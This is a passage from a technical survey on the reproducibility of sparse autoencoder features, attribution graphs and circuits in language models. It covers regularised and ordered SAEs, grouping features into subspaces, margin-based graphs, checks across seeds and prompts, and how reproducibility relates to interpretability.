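An analyst who can retrain from scratch can try to make each run more reproducible. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds a penalty on the SAE's squared weights. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires every feature to resemble real activations. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) trains the features to appear in a fixed order of importance. It compares this method with Matryoshka SAEs, which train each of a few nested portions of a dictionary to reconstruct the activation on its own.

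| Change | Effect on consistency | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weight penalty (Pythia-70M) | Strictly shared features rise from under 2% to about 35% of those still working | About 90% of the dictionary stops working |
| Archetypal features (DINOv2, an image model) | Average cosine of matched features rises from 0.542 to 0.927 | Explained variance falls from 89.5% to 89.3% |
| Ordered features (Gemma-2-2B) | Early features are more stable than in Matryoshka SAEs, but the average over the dictionary is lower | Slightly worse reconstruction and more computing |

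None of these changes requires more active features per input, so the explanations stay as sparse as before.

The weight penalty looks less impressive when measured by the number of shared features rather than their percentage. At $k=40$, it left 1,699 of 16,384 features working. If 35% of those are shared, that is about 600, compared with at most 330 without the penalty. The unpenalised baseline was also unusually poor. Fewer than 10% of its features had a decoder match above 0.7, whereas Lim and colleagues, using a smaller dictionary on the same model and layer, found matches in both other seeds for 64% of features. The penalty may help a better-trained SAE much less.

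The penalty did make features more useful for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations to change its output. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%. However, these rates cover only features for which a language model could write a valid explanation, and 115 of the 300 sampled from the penalised SAE had none. The paper suggests that much of the benefit may come from finding a suitable dictionary size. If so, an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 features might do just as well and is worth trying first.

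**Archetypal SAEs** build each feature as a weighted average of real activations, with weights that are nonnegative and add up to 1. To keep the computation manageable, Fel and colleagues first condense the data into 32,000 representative points, $C$. The dictionary is then

$$D=WC+\Lambda,$$

where $W$ holds the weights and $\Lambda$ is a small correction that lets features move slightly away from the averages. Training can no longer place a feature just anywhere, which leaves fewer ways for two runs to differ.

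The gain in the table is large, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality, but two details make it hard to interpret. In the published pseudocode, each feature starts at one of the representative points, in a fixed order. If all the runs use the same points, they start from the same dictionary, which may account for some of the agreement. The Stable Lasso raised a similar problem by reusing the same weights for every half-sample. Archetypal dictionaries are also much less varied than TopK dictionaries, with a stable rank (a rough count of the directions that carry most of the dictionary's squared length) of 5.9 compared with 142. Features that are more alike within a dictionary will also tend to have higher cosines across runs. Recomputing the points for each run and reporting a chance baseline would show how much of the gain is real.

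The method may not carry over to language models either. Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text and couldn't get competitive reconstruction.

**Ordered SAEs** train every initial portion of the dictionary (feature 1 alone, features 1 and 2 together, and so on) to reconstruct the activation as well as it can. Unlike in an ordinary SAE, swapping two features would therefore change the training loss. Wang and colleagues prove that this method recovers the true features in order of frequency if the data meet the uniqueness condition discussed earlier and training reaches the best solution.

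On artificial data with 100 true features, the average cosine between matched features from different seeds was 0.572 for an ordinary SAE and 0.664 for an ordered SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, with a dictionary of 4,096 features, the ordered SAE was more stable than a Matryoshka SAE with randomly sized portions up to a crossover somewhere between the first 1,024 and 2,048 features, and less stable after it. On Pythia-70M, the crossover came at about 128 features. The ordered SAE therefore suits an analyst who needs a small set of reliable features and can ignore the rest of the dictionary.

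A less drastic change is to tie each feature's encoder direction to its decoder direction. *Aligned Training* (2026) does this by fixing their dot product at 1 and reports better agreement between seeds for both ReLU and TopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B.

### Reporting a group instead of a feature

If a feature doesn't recur but a group containing it does, it is better to report the group. Zhang, Bien and Taeb took the same approach to regression when they compared the subspaces that variables span. For SAEs, the analyst has to find the groups first.

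Features that belong together don't necessarily point in similar directions. Two axes of a plane are perpendicular, and two tiles on opposite sides of a ring point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group features by when they fire. They set $s_i=1$ if feature $i$ is active on an input and $s_i=-1$ if it isn't, and fit the model

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

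The term $h_i$ accounts for how often a feature fires overall. After allowing for all other features, $J_{ij}$ is positive if two features tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Strong values of either sign suggest that the features describe the same concept. In a small test with three features each for colours, days and temperature, grouping features by $J_{ij}$ separated the three concepts clearly, while cosine similarity between decoder directions did not. The method also found a group of features for measurement uncertainty in scientific text, which nobody had specified in advance. But Bhalla and colleagues call such grouping unreliable, because many features take part in more than one concept.

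The analyst then has to check that the group recurs. If $P$ and $P'$ are the projections onto the $r$-dimensional subspaces that the group spans in two runs, a suitable score is

$$\frac1r\operatorname{tr}(PP').$$

The score is 1 if the subspaces are identical and about $r/d$ if they are random, where $r$ is the number of dimensions in each subspace and $d$ is the number in the activation. A three-dimensional group in GPT-2 would score about 0.004 by chance, so even a moderate score would be informative.

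Some groups fail this check. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied such a score to groups of features from a model that predicts protein structures. The score detected a shared subspace in control tests but was low for the real groups. A different way of grouping might have worked better. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared how many features fell into each cluster across runs on the image model CLIP. The rank correlation was 0.95 for its own method, which uses sparse coding, and 0.22 for Matryoshka SAEs. Grouping features therefore doesn't guarantee reproducibility, which still depends on how the dictionary was trained. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) predicts that the starting weights should matter less for subspaces than for single directions, but it doesn't measure this.

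Replacing a feature with a group makes the explanation less specific and less sparse. A single feature has a condition that switches it on and a direction that an engineer can strengthen or remove, but a subspace has neither, because any direction within it is as valid as another. The group's label must also be broader, such as "day of the week" instead of "Wednesday". Describing a position in a three-dimensional group takes three numbers, even if the group counts as one item in the report. And if the model uses particular directions within the subspace, as in the artificial data with 20 features in a plane, the group hides them.

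A group is therefore most useful when it has few dimensions, scores well above chance in new seeds and has a meaning that a reader can state. The analyst can still show the individual features from one run as an example of how to divide the group. If a feature recurs, there is no reason to replace it with a group. If neither the feature nor any small group recurs, the analyst can leave the feature out. If it seems important for a rare behaviour, the analyst can instead report it with its reappearance probability and test its effect on the model directly.

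## Checking an attribution graph before relying on it

An attribution graph can change between runs even if every feature in it recurs. Whoever builds one has to decide which features count as active on the prompt and which connections are strong enough to keep, and a small change in the inputs can reverse either decision.

### How a graph is built

| Step | Choices that can change the graph |
|---|---|
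| Replace the model's feedforward blocks with transcoders | Seed, dictionary size, sparsity rule, whether each transcoder writes to one layer or several |
| Run the prompt and record the active features | Wording of the prompt, cutoff for counting a feature as active |
| Take derivatives between the active features | Which parts of the model to hold fixed, which outputs to explain |
| Prune weak nodes and edges | Pruning thresholds |
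| Group and label the remaining features | Judgement of the person or model writing the labels |

The derivatives give the edges. For SAEs on two neighbouring layers, Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, writes all of them as one matrix,

$$W=EJD .$$

The columns of $D$ are the decoder directions of the earlier layer's features. $J$ is the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that gives the effect of a small change in the earlier activation on the later one. The rows of $E$ are the encoder directions of the later layer's features. The entry $W_{ji}$ is therefore the rate at which the score of later feature $j$ changes with the strength of earlier feature $i$.

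Suppose an earlier feature has the direction $(1,0)$, which $J$ turns into $(0.3,0.4)$, and a later feature has the encoder direction $(0.6,0.8)$. The entry is $0.3\times0.6+0.4\times0.8=0.5$. If the earlier feature is active at strength 2, it adds $2\times0.5=1.0$ to the later feature's score. Ameisen and colleagues use this product as the edge weight.

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) gives the same product for transcoders, where $J$ runs from the output of one feedforward block to the input of a later one. Hanna and Ameisen point out that these effects are exact as long as the model's attention patterns and normalisation stay fixed. Li's version also takes derivatives through the attention and feedforward steps, so in general it is accurate only for small changes.

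An attribution graph includes one error node for each token position and layer, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). Draye and colleagues report a replacement score of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. This score is roughly the share of influence from prompt to output that passes through features instead of error nodes, so the graph leaves about a fifth of the influence unexplained.

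Pruning often adds nodes in order of influence until they account for a chosen share of the total. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) calls this running total cumulative influence. Suppose four nodes carry 50%, 25%, 6% and 5% of the influence, and many tiny nodes carry the rest. An 80% cutoff keeps the first three. If rewording the prompt swaps the third and fourth nodes' shares, the fourth replaces the third in the pruned graph, even though each share changed by only one percentage point.

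### What a hard cutoff does

The selection of active features also has a cutoff. If three features in a TopK SAE with $k=2$ have scores of 1.00, 0.62 and 0.61, an intervention elsewhere in the model that raises the last score by 0.02 makes the third feature active and the second inactive.

| Feature | Score before | Score after | TopK strength before | TopK strength after | ReLU strength before | ReLU strength after |
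|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

C takes B's place, so its strength jumps from 0 to 0.63 while B's drops from 0.62 to 0. ReLU keeps every positive score, so C would change by only 0.02 and B not at all, but the explanation would be less sparse, with three active features instead of two. JumpReLU also has a hard cutoff. With a threshold of 0.615, C would still jump from 0 to 0.63, but B would stay active because the threshold applies to each feature separately.

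Li defines a feature's margin as the distance its score must move before the selection changes. If $p_j$ is the score of feature $j$ and $\theta_k$ is the $k$th largest score, the margin under TopK is

$$\mu_j=\begin{cases}p_j-\max(\theta_{k+1},0) & \text{if the SAE selects } j,\\ p_j-\max(\theta_k,0) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Before the intervention, A has a margin of 0.39, B has 0.01 and C has −0.01. An ordinary attribution graph covers only the features that were active at the start. Here it would predict no change, because A and B keep their scores and C isn't in the graph.

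### How often the selection changes

To measure how common such jumps are, Li zeroed one feature at a time in SAEs for two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, and recorded the effect on the SAE at the next layer. Li did this for every active feature at 512 positions in ordinary text. The error in the table is the size of the prediction error divided by the size of the true change in feature strengths, so 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as predicting no change.

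| SAEs | Interventions that change the selection | Share of the change from entering and leaving features | Median error of the ordinary graph | Median error when selecting again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five public TopK pairs | 74–89% | 73–84% | 0.74–0.80 | 0.03–0.13 |
| Li's own TopK pairs | 92% | 79% | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| One public ReLU pair | 69% | 5% | 0.075 | 0.022 |

The shares of the change use squared strengths and cover only interventions that altered the selection. Features often switch on or off under ReLU too, but this makes little difference because their strengths are near zero when they switch.

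The ReLU pair is also much less sparse. Judging by Li's count of interventions, about 87 of its features were active at each position in the earlier layer, compared with 16 in the public TopK SAE on the same model and layer. Zeroing one feature of 87 will usually disturb the model less than zeroing one of 16, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the selection rule.

Milder interventions are also easier to predict. When Li reduced a feature's strength by 10% instead of removing it, the selection changed in 19–25% of cases on the public TopK pairs, and the ordinary graph's median error was at most 0.02. An ordinary graph can therefore describe small changes well but fail to predict the effect of deleting a feature, which is how researchers often test these graphs.

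### Selecting again

Li's remedy, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to every score in the next layer, including those of inactive features, and then applies TopK again. In the example, it would correctly predict that C replaces B. If the model responds exactly linearly to the intervention, the margin graph's prediction is exact. On the public TopK pairs, 80–90% of the features it predicted would become active did so, and it predicted 82–92% of those that became active.

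Better predictions of the features did not lead to better predictions of the model's behaviour. Li inserted each graph's predicted features into Pythia-70M and measured the change in its preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. Over 4,893 interventions, the average error was 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.285 for the margin graph. Predicting no change every time would have given an average error of 0.237.

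This happens because swapping two features makes the reconstruction jump even when the underlying activation barely moves. In the example, if the cosine between B's and C's directions is 0.7, the swap moves the reconstruction by nearly 0.5, although C's score rose by only 0.02. In the full model, the SAE's reconstruction error changes at the same time and cancels the excess. Li's test kept that error at its old value, so the excess remained. The test covers only one task and one pair of SAEs, but it is a reason not to assume that a feature entering the selection is an important cause of the output.

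The margin graph also does not save time when there are few interventions to test. On an Nvidia A100, using the graph to predict the effects of 48 interventions at one position took 10.3 milliseconds, while rerunning the relevant part of the model took 2.9. The margin graph was also less accurate than the ordinary graph on the public Pythia-70M pair when Li zeroed all 16 active features together (0.670 against 0.631).

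### The same graph from another seed

Li also tested whether the graph from one pair of SAEs can be rebuilt from another pair's graph. Each SAE had 16,384 features and $k=32$. Six pairs differed in starting weights and in the order of their training data, and two more differed only in data order. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the rebuilt graph's squared error to the original graph's squared size, so a perfect copy scores 1 and an empty graph scores 0.

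When Li matched features one-to-one between seeds, the score was only 0.22. It rose to 0.57 when Li wrote each feature as a combination of features from the other seed, while random combinations of the same size scored at most 0.003. The two graphs therefore contain much of the same structure, divided into different features, as one would expect if SAEs split shared subspaces differently.

The improvement depends on how many features each combination may use. On a smaller sample of text, the scores were:

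| Most features allowed per combination | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.246 |
| 2 | 0.336 |
| 4 | 0.403 |
| 8 | 0.463 |
| 16 | 0.521 |
| 32 | 0.568 |

In the first row, several features can share the same partner, so the score is slightly higher than it would be with one-to-one matching. Translating one node into another seed's terms may take up to 32 nodes. Even with that many, 29% of the decoder directions and 76% of the encoder directions had no close fit.

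These scores cover all 16,384 features in each layer, but a graph for a prompt shows only the active ones. Li took the part of one seed's graph that connects its active features and tried to rebuild it from the other seed's graph. The score was 0.85 using all of the other seed's features, but fell to 0.47 using only its active ones. Much of what one graph shows is therefore present in the other SAE, but on features that were inactive on that input.

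Most of the loss was on features near the cutoff. Adding the 10% of inactive features nearest the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while adding a random 10% recovered 11%. But that 10% is about 1,635 features in each layer, compared with 32 active ones. Keeping them all would raise the score to roughly 0.75 but make the graph unreadable. An analyst can store their scores for comparison without drawing them as nodes.

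Sharing the starting weights helped only a little. The two pairs that differed only in data order scored 0.51 with active features alone, so fixing the seed would not have made the graphs repeat.

These results come from small Pythia models, graphs between adjacent layers, and SAEs instead of the transcoders in a full attribution graph. Li trained the SAEs in the seed comparison on about 200 million activations, and the overlap between their features was still rising when training ended. The comparison also kept $k$ at 32 active features per layer, so it doesn't test whether sparser graphs transfer worse. It does show that two graphs with this limit can disagree far more than the SAEs used to build them.

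### Transcoders from different seeds

No published study seems to compare complete attribution graphs built from transcoders with different seeds. The closest evidence concerns the features that would serve as nodes. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained pairs of TopK transcoders on one layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B. The transcoders in each pair differed only in their starting weights. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a feature in the other transcoder.

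| Dictionary size | Shared features | Share of the dictionary | Share of all feature activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | about 30% | 29.6% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | about 13% | 21.6% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | about 2% | 13.7% |

If a graph's nodes were typical of active features, seven in ten nodes at this layer would have no counterpart in the second transcoder, even with the smallest dictionary. All of these transcoders had $k=64$, so the decline in the table is associated with larger dictionaries and not with a change in the number of active features.

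About 78% of the shared features in the smallest dictionary closely match a single neuron of the original model. A neuron's weights are the same whichever seed the transcoder starts from, so both runs have the same target. Many other features in the TopK transcoders had barely moved from their random starting directions, which may be partly due to short training. In a JumpReLU transcoder, by contrast, most of the working features had moved a long way.

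Pruned graphs may be more reproducible than the table suggests, because neuron-like features made up at least 40% of the nodes in late layers for all but one of the public transcoders tested, though they were less common in early layers. An analyst could also use the neurons themselves as nodes, so that the graph doesn't depend on a transcoder seed. Shabalin and Piotrowski built such graphs and found them useful, but they had lower replacement scores than some transcoder graphs at practical levels of sparsity. Neurons also tend to respond to several unrelated things when only weakly active.

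### Prompts and settings

Circuits connect the model's own components, such as attention heads, so research on them shows how much a graph can vary without any change of dictionary. The usual method compares a prompt with a corrupted version, such as "The book on the table" with "The books on the table", and scores each connection by how much it contributes to the change in the output. It then averages the scores over many prompts and keeps the connections with the largest scores.

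*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* traced part of the instability to variation in individual scores. When the researchers measured effects in GPT-2 exactly, the standard deviation of a connection's score across prompts was typically about half its mean. With a common fast approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Averaging over 1,000 prompts reduces this noise to a few percent of the mean, which is still enough to change which connections near the cutoff are kept.

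They then compared whole circuits in GPT-2 and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.561 when they drew bootstrap samples of the prompts, 0.790 with new data sets of the same kind and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. Two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections at an index of 0.561 and 89% at 0.8.

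It seems odd that resampling the prompts matters more than rewriting them. A bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the prompts and repeats others, which may explain part of the difference. The paraphrase average also excludes subject-verb agreement, one of the three tasks, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

Settings can matter even more. For one task on the instruction-tuned Llama model, two variants of the same method found circuits with 28 and 10 connections. Their reported Jaccard index was 0.086, which means they shared only three connections. The difference in size explains some of this, since it limited the index to at most 0.36. But the two circuits were almost equally faithful, each giving a different answer from the full model on about a fifth of the inputs, so an analyst could not have used a faithfulness test to decide which one to report.

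*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) separates noise in the method from real differences between prompts. The standard method moves the input in small steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one and averages the gradients with equal weights. The paper's version weights each gradient by how far the connection's activation moved in that step. Circuits from different samples of prompts then overlapped at least as much as before and were similarly faithful.

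Better scoring didn't remove the effect of wording. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 subject-verb prompts, written from several templates, and found a separate circuit in GPT-2 for each prompt. The circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Wording had a much larger effect here than in the paraphrase experiment, where the average was 0.799, perhaps because that experiment averaged the scores over a whole data set before choosing a circuit. Averaging over templates can produce a stable circuit that combines two different mechanisms.

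Wu and colleagues tested whether sparser models reuse the same circuit for different wordings of a task. They used weight-sparse transformers, which are trained with most of their weights at zero. As the weights became sparser, circuits for different wordings overlapped more. However, in one of the two tasks, their overlap with circuits for a different task rose by a comparable amount, so the sparser models may have been using the same components for everything. The experiment doesn't compare models trained from different seeds, and whether circuits in weight-sparse transformers recur after retraining remains open.

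### A guarantee against small changes in the data

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, apply the idea of stability selection to circuits. They delete each example from the data with probability $p$ before each run of the discovery method, and keep only the components that more than a share $\tau$ of the runs select. The method protects against up to

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

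added, removed or replaced examples.

The formula assumes the worst case, in which the $r$ changed examples reverse the decision in every run that includes any of them. A run excludes all of them with probability $p^r$, so the component keeps a majority of the votes if $\tau-(1-p^r)$ is at least one half. With $p=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$, this condition holds for at most one changed example. For it to hold for ten at the same $\tau$, about 94% of the data would have to be deleted before each run, which requires a large data set.

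Within this limit, the formula guarantees only a majority vote, though Anani and colleagues describe the decision as unchanged. Suppose the discovery method selects a component unless one particular prompt is present. Adding that prompt to the data would lower the component's vote from 100% to 60%, and the 95% rule would then exclude the component.

On three GPT-2 tasks, the stable circuits matched the full model's answers with 38–75% fewer connections than the ordinary method needed, although Anani and colleagues tuned $p$ and $\tau$ separately for each task. Removing components with inconsistent votes made the circuits sparser and more stable, just as a stronger penalty removed noise variables from some lasso lists. The guarantee covers changes to the data, but not to the dictionary or the discovery method.

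### A checking procedure

Before relying on a graph, an analyst can run the following checks, starting with those that need the least computing.

1. **Vary the pruning threshold.** Draw the graph at several thresholds and mark the nodes and paths that appear at all of them. A path that exists at only one setting should not carry the main conclusion.

2. **Change the wording.** Write several prompts that call for the same answer and build a graph for each before averaging anything. If the graphs fall into separate groups, report each group as its own mechanism. For circuits found from a data set, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* tentatively suggests at least 100 bootstrap samples and an average Jaccard index above 0.8.

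3. **Change the seed.** Build the graph again with a second set of transcoders. Draye and colleagues trained a set for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100 processors, so this is feasible for a small model. Since individual features often have no counterpart, compare groups with the same role. Hanna and Ameisen used an automatic rule to find features for a planned word such as "accountant" at the end of a prompt. A feature qualified if it raised the word's score or if the word appeared in five of the ten texts that activated it most. The same kind of rule works on any dictionary. It helps to try it on unrelated words as well, to see how easily a feature can qualify by chance.

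4. **Keep the scores of features near the cutoff.** When a node disappears in a second graph built with the same transcoders, look up its margin. If it is just below the cutoff, the graphs disagree less than they seem to. With a different seed, look for inactive features in the same group. Raising $k$ in a trained SAE or transcoder would bring some of them back, but it would also lengthen the explanation.

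5. **Intervene on the model.** Rerun the model with the important features changed, instead of relying on the effect the graph predicts. Hanna and Ameisen set the planning features to zero where the model had succeeded, and multiplied them by five where it had failed. Zeroing made the correct article less likely and amplifying made it more likely, mainly when that article was "an".

The intervention needs a control. In Hanna and Ameisen's experiment, zeroing random features also sometimes hurt performance, but amplifying them did not improve it, so amplification was the more informative test. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* uses a stricter control, with the same number of random features drawn from the same layers but from outside the groups under study.

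The analyst can also test a path through the graph by holding its intermediate features fixed. When Hanna and Ameisen did this, the effects became much weaker, which is evidence that the planning features act partly through features that promote "a" or "an", as the graph indicates.

It is best to report the absolute change in the output along with any ratio. Wu and colleagues show that a ratio can make a small difference look large when the full model's effect is tiny. If the full model's preference shifts by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.06, the relative error is 500%, but the two differ by only 0.05. If the full model's preference had shifted by 0.50, the same difference would be a 10% error.

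## Weighing reproducibility against interpretability

A feature is interpretable if a reader can say accurately what it responds to. Most studies measure this automatically. A language model reads texts that activate the feature and writes a short explanation. An evaluator model uses the explanation to predict which other texts activate the feature, and the share of correct predictions is the detection score.

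Features that recur are easier to explain, on average, than those that don't, so analysts who favor reproducible features don't generally have to give up interpretability. But many recurring features are still hard to explain, and many that are easy to explain don't recur.

### Do recurring features score higher?

Paulo and Belrose scored all the features in two of their Pythia-160M SAEs. They tested each explanation on 100 texts that activated the feature and 100 that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.72. Features found in more of the nine seeds scored higher on average, but many features found in only one seed also scored well.

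One feature with no counterpart in a second run responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. The matching algorithm paired it with a feature whose cosine similarity with it was only 0.10. The explanation for that feature, characters inside longer words, scored 0.56.

Paulo and Belrose chose this pair by looking for a high score in the first run and a low one in the second, so it proves that clear features can be missing from another run, but not that this is common. The comparison also involves only two runs, and even a feature that reappears 90% of the time has a one in ten chance of being missing from any given run.

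Gerasimov and colleagues found a larger difference in GPT-2, where stable features were about 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to have a perfect detection score. But they tested each explanation on only 14 texts, so the true gap in accuracy may be modest. If the evaluator were right 90% of the time for stable features and 81% for unstable ones, perfect scores would be 4.4 times as common among stable features ($0.90^{14}=0.229$ against $0.81^{14}=0.052$).

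Imperfect scores on this test are also hard to interpret. Twelve of the 14 texts appear to come from places where the feature fires, so an evaluator that always answered yes would score about 0.86. Of roughly 1,600 unstable features, 1,020 scored above 0.7, a threshold lower than that evaluator's score.

Explanations of stable and unstable features differ in content as well as accuracy. Among features that passed the 0.7 mark, the word "substring" appears in 38.9% of explanations for unstable features and 11.3% for stable ones. The word "phrase" appears in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the explanations of 100 features, and it classified the features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy. Even a perfectly interpretable feature can be of little interest, such as one for words that begin with "Tro".

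Making a dictionary more reproducible doesn't seem to make it harder to interpret. The SAE that Gerasimov and colleagues built by pooling recurrent features had an average interpretability score of 0.850, compared with 0.818 for an ordinary SAE. The weight penalty in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* left the average score about the same, at least among the features that received a valid explanation.

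Reproducibility and interpretability may conflict among the most heavily used features. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measured each feature's dominance, meaning its share of the total activation on an input. Across hundreds of SAEs, the most dominant features tended to be less interpretable and more redundant than the others. The ten features that fired most often accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input, and more than 30% in some SAEs.

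Frequent features also tend to recur across dictionaries. When Song and colleagues matched features between two Pythia-160M dictionaries, the most frequent group had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, and the rarest group had 0.51. A few features could therefore be highly reproducible, hard to interpret and present in a large share of explanations. This is a conjecture because it combines results from different SAEs. If it holds, an average over the whole dictionary would hide the problem.

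Greater sparsity may worsen the tradeoff between reproducibility and interpretability. Zhang and Wang found that sparser SAEs concentrate more of their activation in dominant features, a pattern that held in 17 of 18 combinations of architecture and dictionary size for GPT-2. An analyst who lowers $k$ to make features recur should check separately whether the most active features are interpretable.

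### What a model with random weights reveals

An interpretability score can be high even when the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They had a language model explain 100 features from each SAE. An evaluator then judged whether highlighted words in a text were the ones that activated the feature.

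In many settings, especially with larger models, the random models scored about as well as the trained ones. Scores did fall to near chance in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, so the evaluation can detect features with no consistent meaning.

A random network still passes on information about which word it received, so an SAE can learn a feature that fires on one particular word, and the explanation of that feature is correct. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spread over different words. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In random models most features stayed tied to one or a few words.

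A high score is therefore evidence that an explanation predicts when a feature fires, but not that training the language model produced the feature. But Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

Recurrence did separate the two in Gerasimov and colleagues' control. Their SAEs for a GPT-2 with random weights could again reach high detection scores, but the features mostly failed to recur over a wide range of cut-offs. Comparing seeds thus revealed a failure that the interpretability scores did not show.

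The control used one architecture and one SAE design, and it doesn't prove that a recurring feature reflects something the model learned. A very common word could produce a similar feature in every run, regardless of how the model uses it. An analyst can check for this by looking for a feature with the same firing pattern in SAEs trained on the random model. Comparing feature directions wouldn't work, because the two models don't share a coordinate system.

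### Should consistency come first?

Song and colleagues argue that feature consistency should be a priority. If every training run produces new features, researchers have to identify and label them all again, and nobody can replicate a circuit built from them. Methods that steer a model, remove knowledge from it or compare two dictionaries already assume that features are well-defined. Consistency matters even more when a company trains an SAE on private data. Outsiders can't inspect the data, so seeing a feature recur across runs is one of the few signs they have that it isn't an accident of one run.

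They accept that exploratory work can use features from a single run, but want consistency measured before anyone makes claims about causes or safety. They answer the objection that circuits matter more than features by arguing that a circuit is hard to validate if the features it connects change from run to run.

Paulo and Belrose instead treat a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", one of many ways to divide up what a model computes. On this view, there may be no complete and unique list of features for different runs to agree on. If a feature predicts the text it fires on and changing it has the expected effect, it doesn't count against the feature that another run divided the same activity differently.

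Song and colleagues reply that high consistency is attainable, citing their score of 0.80, and that a useful decomposition is more useful if its parts are stable. The second point is sound, but the first is weaker because an average of 0.80 could still include a minority of features with no counterpart at all. Agreement can also come from the training setup, as the shared seed of the Gemma Scope SAEs suggests.

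Statisticians have a more flexible version of the demand for consistency. In *Stability*, Yu (2013) argues that a conclusion should, at a minimum, hold under reasonable changes to the data and the method. Stability in this sense is always relative to an aim and a particular kind of change. Reaching the same conclusion may or may not require the same list of variables each time.

In Yu's main example, from neuroscience, researchers used the lasso to predict brain activity at more than 2,000 locations from features of the films people were watching. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation alone gave lists of features too unstable to interpret. When Yu and a colleague also took the stability of the estimates into account, the lists became 60% shorter and lost only 1.3% of their predictive performance.

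A result can repeat perfectly and still be wrong. With enough data, the lasso in the earlier three-variable example selected the irrelevant variable every time. Yu and Kumbier (2019), in *Veridical Data Science*, call stability "a prerequisite for knowledge", but pair it with a separate reality check, usually prediction of new observations. The closest equivalent for a feature is to change it and check whether the model's output changes as the explanation predicts.

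### When disagreement is informative

Leo Breiman gave the name "Rashomon effect" to cases where many different models fit the same data about equally well. The name comes from a Japanese film with four conflicting accounts of a murder. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) describes the models as reaching the same accuracy by processing the data in substantially different ways.

In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) scrambled one variable at a time in a 23-variable data set on loan defaults and measured how much each model's loss rose.

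| Model | Accuracy | External risk estimate | Recent credit inquiries | Revolving credit burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Additive risk model | 73.8% | 1% | 8% | 0% |

The models' accuracies are within two percentage points of each other, but the most important of these three variables differs between models. Someone who fitted only the logistic regression might report that revolving credit drives the predictions. That is true of the logistic regression, but a model can be accurate without using the variable that way.

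Rudin and colleagues see this mostly as an opportunity, because if many models are equally good, some are probably simple. A decision tree with only seven leaves reached about 72% accuracy on the same data. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) argues that a simple model is more likely to exist when the set of good models is large.

The argument also explains part of the apparent tradeoff between sparsity and reproducibility. The conditions that make an accurate sparse model likely to exist also make it likely that there are others. A procedure that returns only one of them may return a different one the next time it is run, even though neither model is faulty.

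Breiman's own remedy was to combine many good models into one. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) points out that the same problem may recur, because many different combinations may fit equally well. The alternative is to study how much a variable matters across the whole set of good models. For small decision trees, algorithms can now list all the good models, and analysts can report several of them, as with the inflated argmax.

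Nobody can list all the good dictionaries for a language model, so the dictionaries from a handful of seeds are only a small sample. With so many to choose from, an analyst can also pick whichever explanation is most convenient. Reporting how the alternatives differ guards against this.

### The level of detail that has to repeat

In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) found that one part of an explanation was more reproducible than another. The study examined neural networks that plan delivery routes for 50 customers, one stop at a time. An attribution method estimated how much each customer and each type of information influenced each choice. Afifi trained six network designs with four seeds each and compared the explanations.

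| Design | Agreement on the most influential customer | Agreement on the most influential type of information |
|---|---|---|
| Attention encoder, rules enforced | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Attention encoder, rules learned | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Graph encoder, rules enforced | 0.52 | 0.81 |
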